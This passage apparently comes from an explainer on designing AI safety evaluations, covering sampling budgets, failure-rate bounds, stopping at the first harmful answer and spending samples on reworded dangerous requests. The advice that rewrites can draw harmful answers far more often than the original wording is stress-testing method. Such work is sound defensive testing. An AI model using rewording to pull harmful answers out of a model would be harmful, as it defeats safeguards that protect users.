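If a run finds no failures, spending the first $900 lowers the highest plausible failure rate from 95% to 3%, which seems well worth it for almost any evaluation. Lowering it further to 0.03% costs a hundred times as much. A company about to release a model to millions of people can easily justify that for the most dangerous categories of request, but many outside researchers can't afford it. Developers can also reduce the cost with importance sampling.

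An evaluation that collects 30,000 responses can sample 300 requests 100 times each or 30,000 requests once each. If requests fail in the same pattern as in the pooling example, with an average rate of 0.5%, the standard error of the estimated average falls from about 0.10 percentage points with 300 requests to about 0.04 with 30,000. But with only one response per request, evaluators can't tell whether a few requests fail often or many fail rarely, so they can't predict what happens when users try again.

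Testers could save money by stopping as soon as a request produces a harmful answer. This does not affect the share of requests that produce one within 100 attempts, but it inflates the failure rate per attempt if testers calculate that rate as one divided by the number of attempts made. For a request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, that calculation gives 4.7% on average, because early failures produce very high estimates.

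A sensible compromise is to take 100 samples of every request and then use the remaining samples on the dangerous requests that had no failures. Some of these should go to new wordings, which can fail far more often than the original. Instead of taking another 1,000 samples of the original wording, a tester could try 25 rewrites 40 times each. A rewrite that failed 19% of the time would almost certainly produce a harmful answer within 40 attempts, while an original wording that failed once in a million attempts would most likely produce none in 1,000.
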